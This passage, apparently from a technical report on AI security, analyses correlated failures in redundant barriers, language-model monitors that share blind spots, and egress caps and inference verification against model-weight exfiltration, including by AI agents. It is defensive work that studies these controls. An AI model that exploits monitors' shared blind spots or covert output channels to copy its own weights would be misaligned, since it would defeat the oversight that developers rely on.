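Both rankings depend on the estimated probabilities, which is a serious weakness when the threat is intelligent. Suppose an unusually skilled attacker is certain to steal a credential and bypass the approval step. The server's importance then falls to zero on both measures, because the attacker no longer needs it, and the Birnbaum importance of the unnoticed transfer rises from 0.069 to 1. The minimal prevention sets stay the same, since they depend only on the structure of the tree. This is a good reason to choose a prevention set first and then use the rankings to improve it, as Blanchard and colleagues did.

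### Difficulty instead of likelihood

Youngblood and colleagues doubt that anyone can credibly estimate the likelihood of an attack, because attackers differ in their abilities and aims and can change their plans. An alternative, first developed for physical security, is to describe each scenario by its consequences and its difficulty for the attacker. The most worrying scenarios are those for which no other attack is both easier and at least as harmful. A defender would make these harder first, and would require the most harmful attacks to be the most difficult.

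This requires some way to measure difficulty. Top Event Prevention Analysis currently counts protected events, which treats a weak password and a guarded vault as equal. Youngblood and colleagues mention an alternative from the study of earthquakes. Engineers sometimes rate a combination of failures by its toughest component, because the combination can't occur unless the earthquake is strong enough to break that component.

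The choice of measure affects how a developer would defend its weights. If difficulty depends on the number of barriers, the developer should add barriers to every route. If it depends only on the hardest step, several weak barriers add nothing, and the developer should build one very strong barrier at a bottleneck. The earthquake rule probably undervalues weak barriers against human attackers or AI agents. A strong enough earthquake shakes everything at once, but an attacker usually has to get past barriers one after another and risks detection each time, so even a weak barrier can add some protection.

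Youngblood and colleagues had no working measure of difficulty in 2024. They planned exercises in which experts would discuss specific cyber attacks and try to agree on how hard each would be. They also noted that the methods ordinary safety work uses to find hazards may not yet fully cover cyber attacks, so some cut sets may be missing from the list.

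## Separate barriers that fail together

At prevention level two, every route has a backup. The backup helps only if it still works after the first control has failed, and most risk calculations rely on the assumption that it does. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time, multiplying gives a 0.01% chance that both fail, but this is correct only if one barrier's failure doesn't make the other's more likely.

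Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more items from a single shared cause, close enough together in time that the system may not complete its task. The cause may be extreme heat, a piece of hardware that both barriers depend on, or a mistake during maintenance. Zio (2025) gives the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant as an example, and warns that an analysis that omits such causes grossly underestimates risk. Zio argues that modern systems still fail despite plenty of redundancy because a shared cause can defeat all the redundant barriers.

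Analysts can show some shared causes explicitly in the fault tree. If two alarms use the same power supply, its failure becomes a basic event that disables both. For nuclear plants, the IAEA uses common-cause events to cover other dependencies that may matter but whose mechanism the tree does not show. The analyst then has to estimate the probability of failures whose causes nobody has identified.

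### The beta factor

The simplest way to supply that number is the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that one barrier fails, and let β be the share of its failures that also disable the other barrier. A shared cause then has probability βQ, and each barrier fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)Q. The chance that both fail is approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

With Q = 1% and β = 10%, this is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. This is about eleven times the 0.01% that simple multiplication gives, even though 90% of each barrier's failures are independent of the other barrier.

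| Identical barriers on the route | Chance that all fail, none shared | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 0.1001% |

If a tenth of the failures are shared, a third barrier adds almost no protection. Adding barriers cannot reduce the risk below βQ, so the defender has to make each barrier more reliable or make the barriers less alike.

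The same problem affects the weights example. Controls on the stolen credential (a), the compromised server (c) and the unnoticed transfer (e) each made their event ten times rarer, and together they reduced the chance of loss to 0.00007. Suppose that each control fails one time in ten, and that some share of those failures disables all three.

| Share of failures in common | Chance of loss with all three controls |
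|---|---|
| none | 0.00007 |
| 10% | 0.00013 |
| 50% | 0.00036 |
| 100% | 0.00069 |

The last figure is the same as for a single control on e, because three controls that always fail together protect no better than one.

Nuclear engineers estimate the shared portion from records of real failures. Suppose the records for pairs of pumps contain 100 failure events, of which 95 disabled one pump and 5 disabled both. The alpha-factor model uses shares of events, so α₁ = 0.95 and α₂ = 0.05, whereas β is the share of one pump's failures that also disabled the other. Each pump failed alone about 47.5 times and with its partner 5 times, so β is 5/52.5, or about 9.5%. Confusing α₂ with β would therefore cause an error of almost a factor of two. The alpha-factor model can also represent a cause that disables two barriers out of three, while the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables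 them all.

US nuclear analysts can draw on a national collection of such records. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, estimate the parameters from data through 2020, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* provides general starting values. Software has no comparable collection, and Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, developed their method partly because data on shared software failures were too scarce to estimate the parameters.

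Some industries estimate β with a checklist when data are scarce. Under the international safety standard IEC 61508, analysts score a system's design, construction and operation, then convert the score into β. An AI developer could do something similar, but the result would be a structured guess. It would be safer to try several values, as in the table above, and see whether the plan still looks acceptable when β is 50%.

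### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Redundancy works well for machines partly because identical parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that redundancy does not automatically work as well for software. Programs fail because of design faults rather than wear, and every copy of a program has the same faults.

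N-version programming is meant to avoid this. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority is tiny.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested directly whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs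 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a program already put through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 cases with multiple failures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the evidence was much stronger than that level suggests, since the observed count was 100 standard deviations above the expected one.

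The overlap varied widely between pairs. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program also failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Another Irvine program failed on 260 cases, but never on the same case as any of the nine Virginia programs. A defender who could measure the overlap would therefore do much better to choose a pair of barriers with little overlap than to pick two at random.

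About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

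That is enough to produce shared failures even if the programmers have no influence on each other. Suppose that 2% of cases are hard, that any program fails on half of the hard cases, and that nobody fails on the rest. Each program then fails 1% of the time. Two programs both fail on a quarter of the hard cases, which is 0.5% of all cases, or fifty times the 0.01% that multiplication gives. In general, if θ is the chance that a program fails on a given case, then

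chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Multiplication gives only the first term. The second is zero only if every case is equally hard.

### The dispute over the result

N-version programming was already in use in 1986. The Airbus A310 had two different programs for its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg. The experiment drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of the method, and his former students. They objected that the experiment's student programmers had followed no common development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small for the programs to differ much. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, in which identical faults were rare.

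Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published. They also argued that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail together, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA team had not tested for independence, and had worked from a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which in Knight and Leveson's view left little room for the programs to differ.

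The reply is one side's argument, and that side chose which of its critics' statements to quote. Its best evidence comes from a separate NASA-led project, which collected 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one that UCLA recommended, and ran them on 921,000 cases. The group that analysed the results, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This makes it hard to maintain that a more careful process would have eliminated the problem.

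The same data show that voting still helps a good deal.

| Experiment | Average failure rate of one program | Average for three programs that vote |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
| NASA | 0.006 | 0.0002 |

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, three programs together failed about 17 times less often than one. If their failures had been independent, the failure rate would have been about 0.000001, an improvement of several hundred times. An engineer who assumed independence would have correctly expected a benefit but overestimated it by a factor of more than thirty.

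Knight and Leveson claimed only that a safety analysis should not assume independence, not that the method was useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption at the extremely low failure rates that critical systems require. US aviation rules, for example, allow about one critical failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. An AI safety case would have the same weakness if it multiplied the failure rates of the system's barriers to reach a figure like one in ten million a year.

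### Counting the flaws an attacker needs

The experiments used random inputs, but an attacker deliberately looks for the hard cases. In the example above, where 2% of cases are hard, an attacker who found them would get past both programs 25% of the time instead of 0.5%. Failure rates measured in normal use, and any β estimated from them, are therefore poor guides to security.

*k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) assumes that nobody can measure the likelihood of zero-day flaws, which are software flaws the defender does not yet know about. Instead of using probabilities, it counts the distinct zero-day flaws an attacker would need for each attack route. A flaw used twice counts once, and k is the smallest count over all the routes. A network with a higher k is safer because an attacker is less likely to have several different zero-day flaws at the same time that all work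 against that network.

Their first example has two machines. Machine 1 runs a web server and a remote-login program. Machine 2, which holds the asset, runs the same login program, and a firewall blocks outside connections to it. No software has any known flaw, so an ordinary attack graph would show no route at all. With unknown flaws, there are three:

- through the web server on machine 1, then the login program on machine 2;
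- through the login program on machine 1, then the login program on machine 2;
- through the firewall, then the login program on machine 2.

Let w, s and f stand for unknown flaws in the web server, the login program and the firewall. In the algebra of fault trees, the attacker succeeds if

w·s + s·s + f·s = s,

because s·s is just s, and the other two terms then drop out. There appear to be two barriers on every route, but one flaw in the login program is enough, so k = 1. Room S in the nuclear example, which gave access to both a cooling system and its backup, was the same kind of weakness.

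Now suppose that machine 2 has a different login program, with its own flaw t. The expression becomes

w·t + s·t + f·t = (w + s + f)·t,

and k rises to 2. Wang and colleagues get the same improvement without new software, by restricting which outside addresses can reach the login program on machine 1. The attacker then needs a flaw in that filter as well.

In the earlier discussion of company networks, one patch closed three routes at once because they shared software. Sharing software also helps an attacker who finds a flaw the defender doesn't know about, since the same exploit can work on every barrier that runs that software.

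Finding k exactly is NP-hard, but a fast method can check whether a network reaches a fixed target such as k = 3. It is less clear how high the target should be. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked industrial control systems, used four unknown flaws, so k = 3 would not have been enough. Wang and colleagues note that a defender needs a larger k when more unknown flaws are in circulation. The count also treats all flaws as equally hard to find. *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, by Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, points out that the method assumes a complete attack graph.

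The count is most useful for testing changes that seem likely to improve security. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an administrator wants to add a backup server so that an attacker must compromise two machines instead of one. The count, k, is 2 in the original network. Depending on where the backup goes, k stays at 2, rises to 3 or falls to 1. It stays at 2 when one flaw works against both servers, and it falls when the backup's connection opens an easier way to the original server. Backup copies of model weights are worse, because a thief needs only one copy and each extra copy is another target.

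### Where different software helps

Replacing one product with another does not always raise k. Wang and colleagues describe three web servers that run the same software and stand side by side in front of a critical machine. One flaw would compromise all three. Using three different products would still not raise k, because an attacker needs to get through only one server.

It may even make matters worse. In *Network Diversity*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues assign probabilities to the two situations. They assume that an attacker has an 8% chance of being able to exploit a given product and, with that ability, a 90% chance of succeeding against any particular copy.

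| Arrangement of two barriers | Same product | Different products |
|---|---|---|
| one behind the other, so the attacker must pass both | 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 6.5% | 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% |
| side by side, so the attacker must pass either | 0.08 × 0.99 = 7.9% | 1 − 0.92 × 0.92 = 15.4% |

Using different products makes the attacker's task ten times harder when the barriers stand one behind the other, but almost twice as easy when they stand side by side, because the attacker then has two chances to find a product with a usable flaw. Zhang and colleagues derived the 8%, a nominal value, from a scoring system for software flaws, so only the direction of the two effects is informative. In the beta-factor model, two copies of one product in this example have a β of 90%, since an attacker who gets past the first will get past the second nine times out of ten.

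A developer should therefore vary the software along each route and standardise it across parallel entrances. Simply counting the different products in a network does not distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues show this with a measure from ecology, the effective number of species:

r = 1/(p₁^p₁ · p₂^p₂ · …),

where each p is the share of machines that run a given product. Four machines split evenly between two products have an effective number of 2. If three run one product and the fourth runs the other, it is about 1.75. The measure corrects for uneven numbers but ignores where the machines are. Their second measure takes position into account. It divides the smallest number of distinct products on any route to the asset by the smallest number of steps on any route.

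Products with different names or version numbers may also share much of their code. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the Chrome browser from two development branches, all released within about a day and a half. Between two of these versions, 9,338 of roughly 75,000 files had changed, and about 87.5% were the same. Versions within one branch were almost identical. A flaw in the unchanged files would probably affect both branches.

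In simulations, software diversity protected well-guarded networks better than exposed ones. It stopped many more attacks when the attacker could use only a tenth of the possible exploits at the start than when half were available. It also worked better against simple worms, which could exploit one to three products, than against more capable attackers. Diversity may therefore help least against the capable attackers that most worry AI developers.

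### Language models that make the same mistakes

One of the barriers around an AI model may be another AI model that reviews its work. Research on language models suggests that two reviewers from different companies would overlap more in the problems they catch than their separate origins would imply.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

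| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some pairs of models almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.9% of such questions.

More accurate models also agreed more. On Helm, under the researchers' statistical model, two models of average accuracy share about 60% of their wrong answers, and two that are each one standard deviation more accurate share about 74%. A shared company adds only 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, higher accuracy adds about 5 points, which is less than a shared company (7) or a shared architecture (8). Faulty questions may account for part of accuracy's effect. If the answer key is wrong, two good models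 will agree on the true answer and both be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues also simulated companies that screen job applicants with language models, which resembles a row of barriers. Each company interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 companies ranked people at random, all of them would reject the same applicant 0.75²⁰ of the time, or about 0.3%. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, the rate was around 20%. Some of these rejections are correct, because some applicants really are less suitable for the job, but multiplying the 20 rejection rates would still underestimate the share rejected by every company by a factor of more than 60.

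The measure of shared wrong answers does not translate directly into β. A monitor that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has just one way to be wrong, so the important question is whether two monitors are wrong about the same cases. An older measure, error consistency, captures this. If c is the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c₀ is the share to expect by chance, then

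error consistency = (c − c₀)/(1 − c₀).

If two monitors are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so c₀ = 0.82. If they are instead both right or both wrong in 94% of cases, the error consistency is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67, and they are both wrong in 7% of cases rather than 1%. For two equally good monitors that rarely fail, error consistency is almost equal to β. A developer could therefore estimate β for a pair of AI monitors by running both on the same test cases, which is much easier than collecting decades of data on pump failures.

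Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* so that it also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They used it to study models as judges. Nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions, without seeing the correct answers.

The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because models similar to a capable judge tend to be capable too. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama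 model 51%.

Kim and colleagues found the same mechanism, in which a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given that answer itself. A monitor with this weakness would miss the errors that a similar model is most likely to make. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, using a more capable monitor will reduce Q but raise β.

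The models in both studies are well over a year old, and exam questions differ from attempts to steal weights or start a rogue deployment. The overlap could be smaller for monitors with special training, or larger if a capable model learned which actions its reviewers overlook. A developer would have to measure the overlap for its own monitors on realistic cases.

### One strong barrier or several weaker ones

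Two barriers that each fail 1% of the time, with a tenth of their failures shared, are about as good as one barrier that fails 0.1% of the time. If the single barrier costs less, it looks like the better choice, but this calculation assumes that no barrier is ever missing altogether. When one is missing because of maintenance, a configuration error or an attacker who has switched it off, the pair still stops 99% of attempts, while the single-barrier design stops none. The second barrier therefore mainly protects against the complete loss of the first, and it does so only if whatever removes the first leaves the second in place.

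Diversity has drawbacks. N versions of a program cost roughly N times as much as one, which confined the method mostly to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. But if the same model writes all the versions, or several models with similar weaknesses do, the versions may share more faults than those written by Knight and Leveson's students. Every extra component can also fail or contain a flaw, and staff have to learn, update and monitor it. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make a system less reliable if the individual parts are not good enough.

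Some of these drawbacks depend on how the system combines the barriers. The Airbus and the Swedish railway compared the outputs of their two programs instead of letting them vote. If the outputs differed, the aircraft's system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures, while the railway's signals turned red. Such a system gives a wrong output only if both programs make matching errors, but it stops more often because either program can cause a stop. An AI developer could accept these extra stops more easily for rare and serious actions, such as copying weights to another location, than for the thousands of routine actions its AI agents take every day.

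The most promising pairs probably combine barriers that work on different principles. Two language models that review an agent's actions may misjudge the same action. A cap on outgoing data applies to every action, however innocent it looks to a reviewer. The reviewer and the cap would therefore share few causes of failure, unless the same administrator account could change the settings of both.

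## Weight exfiltration: limiting the data that can leave

The bottleneck in the weights example is the unnoticed transfer (e), and the most direct way to guard it is to cap outgoing data. In the attack graph for weight theft, an outside hacker starts on the internet, an employee starts with an account inside the company, and an AI agent may start on a machine close to the weights. Each needs different steps to reach the file, but anyone who then sends a copy over the network has to use the links out of the environment that holds the weights.

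The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while the text it writes takes up very little space. An egress limit uses this difference by capping how much data may leave a protected computing environment in a given time, so that a complete copy of the weights could take years to get out.

### Which routes cross the outbound link

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, based on published sources and interviews with more than thirty experts. For most of them, the researchers found evidence of use in a real attack. Many of the vectors are single steps, and RAND counts a step as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. A defender therefore still has to work out how the steps link into complete attack paths.

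The last column below is not RAND's. It follows from how each kind of attack works.

| Category | Vectors | Example | Does a copy leave by the guarded network link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | using a software flaw that nobody has patched | usually |
| Compromised credentials | 4 | tricking an employee into giving up a password | usually |
| Undermined access control | 4 | a flaw in the login system | usually |
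| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | a less secure copy kept elsewhere | not if the copy is elsewhere |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | imitating the model from its answers | sometimes |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | picking up signals that hardware gives off | sometimes |
| Physical access | 7 | a break-in | usually not |
| Supply chain | 3 | a supplier's compromised equipment | usually |
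| Human intelligence | 5 | bribing an employee | depends on whether the employee sends or carries the copy |

The four categories marked "usually" contain 15 of the 38 vectors, and for these the outbound link is a bottleneck. Physical access is the largest category, and someone who carries the weights out on a storage device bypasses the link. An attacker who trains an imitation on the model's answers does use the link, but only as a customer would, and needs much less data than the weights contain. A cap on one link therefore leaves many vectors to other controls, although the number of vectors in a category doesn't measure its risk. RAND warns that heavy investment against one category does not make up for gaps in another.

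RAND also defines five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable kind of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | A measure that affects copies or exits | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | sensitive data stays inside the organisation | – |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets | weights only on servers, with every copy monitored | – |
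| SL3 | criminal groups and insiders | software interfaces that make copying harder | 2 |
| SL4 | most operations by leading state hackers | hardware-enforced limits on output | 4 |
| SL5 | the top-priority operations of the most capable states | a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use | 8 |

Limits on output first appear at SL4, where RAND no longer trusts software alone for the most critical protections. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered rate limits extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Much of this disagreement is probably about how much data an organisation has to send out.

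### How long a copy would take

If a thief can use the whole link, the time needed to copy the weights out is their size divided by the daily cap on outgoing data. With a cap of two gigabytes a day, two terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) of weights would take 1,000 days to leave. If a service must send out two terabytes of answers every day, its cap has to be at least that high, so the same weights could leave in one day.

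Two further quantities matter. A thief may be able to compress the weights before sending them, and may be able to use only part of the outgoing data without anyone noticing. The time is then

days = W / (k · f · C),

where W is the size of the weights, k is the factor by which the thief can shrink them, C is the amount of data that leaves each day, and f is the share of it that the thief can use.

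Slowing a theft gives the developer a chance to notice it and leaves the model more outdated by the time the theft is complete, but delay alone does not stop the theft. Suppose the developer has a 1% chance of discovering the theft on any given day.

| Situation | Days needed | Chance that nobody notices in time |
|---|---|---|
| cap of 2 GB a day | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| same cap, weights shrunk tenfold | 100 | 37% |
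| 2,000 GB of output a day, all usable | 1 | 99% |
| 2,000 GB a day, 0.5% usable | 200 | 13% |
| 2,000 GB a day, 0.5% usable, weights shrunk tenfold | 20 | 82% |

The last column is very sensitive to the days needed. Making the weights ten times smaller raises the thief's chance of success from near zero to more than a third. Assuming a fixed 1% daily chance of discovery also favors the defender, since a slow leak may be harder to spot than a fast one. If the daily chance falls in proportion to the speed of the leak, slowing the thief down does not change the total chance of discovery. The cap then helps mainly because the stolen model is out of date by the time the copy is complete.

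*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* distinguishes three speeds of leak. A fast leak, such as 10,000 servers each sending out one ten-thousandth of the weights, ends before people can react. A leak over days or weeks gives security staff time to intervene. By the time a leak over months or years finishes, the model may no longer be worth having. The cap on outgoing data has to apply to the total across all servers, because with a separate limit of two gigabytes a day on each, 10,000 servers sending at an even rate could leak the whole two-terabyte file in less than three hours.

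Two gigabytes a day is about 330 million words of plain text, at six bytes a word. This is plenty for a research team reading results but far too little for a popular chatbot. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive said that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, which is roughly 600 gigabytes. At that rate, a two-terabyte file could leave in a little over three days. An egress limit therefore works best for a model used internally, and a public service needs ways to reduce either its output or the share of it that a thief can use.

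### From a proposal to a control in use

Ryan Greenblatt argued for egress limits in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He compares the size of a model's weights with the total data the model sends out over its lifetime. A common rule for efficient training is to use about 20 tokens (pieces of words) for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights). A developer that expected a model to write far more tokens than that would usually do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt concludes that a company's best model will probably send out at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its own weights contain.

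A few orders of magnitude could still be a factor of a thousand, so the proposal depends on compression. Greenblatt imagines a future model that has 100 terabytes of weights and writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of eight billion people. The total size of the books depends on the number of bits per token, which is about 17 without compression.

| Bits per token | Total output | Compared with the weights |
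|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1,700 TB | 17 times as large |
| 1 | 100 TB | the same size |
| 0.1 | 10 TB | a tenth of the size |

Fabien Roger got below one bit per token in a small experiment for the proposal. Greenblatt thought reaching 0.1 bits would need further measures, such as training the large model to write more predictably.

He also suggests that users' prompts, a model's intermediate reasoning and the draft answers it rejects do not need to leave the protected area. Researchers who need a lot of output could work in a second protected area next to the first. The developer could also regularly rearrange the weights in ways that do not change the model's behaviour, so that pieces copied at different times would be hard to fit together.

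Greenblatt, who stresses that he is not a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that the idea would cheaply prevent anyone from taking the weights without getting past physical security, and about a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence. He expected it to work less well for a company's cheaper models, which often generate far more text relative to their size.

A year later, Anthropic was using a version of the idea. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" egress controls that accompanied the release of its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic considered six attack vectors. Four give an attacker initial access, through employees' devices, suppliers, physical attacks or cloud systems. The fifth is expanding limited access into greater access. The egress controls address the sixth, getting the data out, which an attacker still has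 to do after using any of the others.

Anthropic used this bottleneck as one layer of defence in depth, and the egress controls were among more than 100 new controls. Access to the weights also requires a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices block software that is not on an approved list, and some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews. In the weights example, these measures make the stolen credential (a), the bypassed approval (b) and the compromised server (c) less likely, while the egress controls make the unnoticed transfer (e) less likely.

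In 2025, Anthropic's limits were not yet low enough to protect the weights on their own. Anthropic expected that they would eventually make it very difficult to remove the weights before somebody noticed, even if an attacker had compromised much of its system. Setting the limits had already helped, because Anthropic had to find out how data was flowing out of its systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. A developer that tries to introduce a cap may therefore discover exits missing from its attack graph.

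The protections are meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not against insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights, or states that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which aren't connected to outside networks, and called egress controls a step in that direction.

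Since then, the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has turned the idea into a specific requirement for SL5, the most demanding level of security. It proposes rules that would let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it assumes attackers with the resources of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to a billion dollars. Companies would air-gap the whole network for developing and running their most sensitive models. Within that network, the weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building, and hardware would cap the data that can leave an enclave. The cap is meant to hold even if every attempt to detect the theft fails.

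Under the draft, each company would set its own cap, based on the size of its model and how long it wants to delay a thief. Anything too large for the link has to travel on encrypted physical media. This is a heavy burden for companies that train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange very large updates. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily deliveries of these updates as one speculative solution, and acknowledge that the rule may make training across distant sites infeasible.

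Their main use case is a company whose AI systems do much of its AI research. Limiting outgoing data works best here because such a company gets more of its value from models used internally, so relatively little output has to leave. The company can also reduce outgoing traffic by placing systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, removing a model's reasoning from its answers, or sending out only summaries of results.

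### Making the legitimate output smaller

A developer that cannot reduce its customers' use of a model can still compress the answers. In Greenblatt's scheme, the developer keeps a copy of a weaker model, whose theft would do little harm, on each side of the guarded link. The weaker model predicts each token of the answer, so the inner system sends only the information needed to confirm or correct the predictions, and the outer system reconstructs the text.

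If the weaker model gives the right token a probability of p, an efficient code needs about −log₂ p bits for it. A token with a probability of 99% needs about 0.014 bits, one at 50% needs 1 bit, and one at 0.1% needs about 10 bits. Less data therefore has to cross the link when the weaker model imitates the stronger one more closely.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far this can go. The last column of the table applies their results to the service that sends out two terabytes a day and assumes that a thief could use everything that is left.

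| Method | Compressed size as a share of the original | Days for two terabytes to leave |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 1 |
| ordinary file compression | about 33% | 3 |
| prediction by a language model | about 7% | 14 |
| shorter rewrite, then prediction | about 3.4% | 29 |
| ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06% to 0.4% | 250 to 1,700 |

Unlike prediction alone, the rewrite changes the wording. But when Rinberg and colleagues selected for text that compressed well, they found no loss of correct answers on a mathematics test or a programming test.

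The most extreme method sends yes-or-no answers instead of text. A small model outside the link drafts a response and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model answers them, and the small model revises its draft. An identical small model inside the link can generate the same questions, so only the ten answers have to cross, at one bit each.

The small model went on to solve between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had originally got wrong and the large model had got right. But a good part of this improvement came from the extra thinking, which Rinberg and colleagues isolated by letting the small model answer its own questions, with nothing crossing the link.

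| Test | Recovered with its own answers | Recovered with the large model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| school mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| geometry (MATH) | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| programming (MBPP) | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| competition mathematics (AIME) | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| difficult expert questions (HLE) | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The large model's ten bits added about nine percentage points in geometry, very little in programming, and nothing in competition mathematics. On the hardest tests, over 90% of the large model's advantage did not cross the link. Customers who pay for a better model would not accept this as the norm. Rinberg and colleagues suggest starting with the questions and, whenever the result is not good enough, trying a rewrite and then exact compression. A realistic average for a public service is therefore probably much closer to the 3% or 7% in the table than to 0.06%, which means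 weeks of delay instead of years. All these methods also require more computing.

### Checking that the output matches the model

Compression reduces C, the amount of data that leaves, while inference verification reduces f, the share of that data a thief can use. Inference verification targets an intruder who has taken over the servers that run the model and tampers with its answers to carry data out.

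A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second run should choose the same tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a system with three steps:

1. A server outside the intruder's control records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of the records and checks whether the model would really have chosen those tokens.
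3. Security staff investigate answers that differ too much from what the model should have written.

The match is never perfect, because processors round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the tests, this left the next token undetermined at about 2% of positions. If two tokens are acceptable at each of these positions, an intruder can send one bit by choosing between them, but can send nothing at the other positions. This gives an average of 0.02 bits per token, roughly 0.1% of the 17 or so bits available if the intruder could choose any token. This calculation is simplified, and the measured bound was looser because the checker has to accept some unusual tokens that the model legitimately generates.

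The researchers tested the method on four openly available models with up to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, an intruder who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the information in the output, which makes theft more than 200 times slower. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and its service sends out about a terabyte a day, stealing them would take over 200 days instead of about one.

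Checking an answer takes less compute than writing one, because the trusted server already has the complete text and can examine all the tokens in parallel. This is typically at least three times as efficient as generating them one by one. The server also needs to check only a sample of the messages. A terabyte a day is about 500 million messages of two kilobytes each. If an intruder has tampered with 1% of them, a random sample of 0.02% contains about 1,000 altered messages on average.

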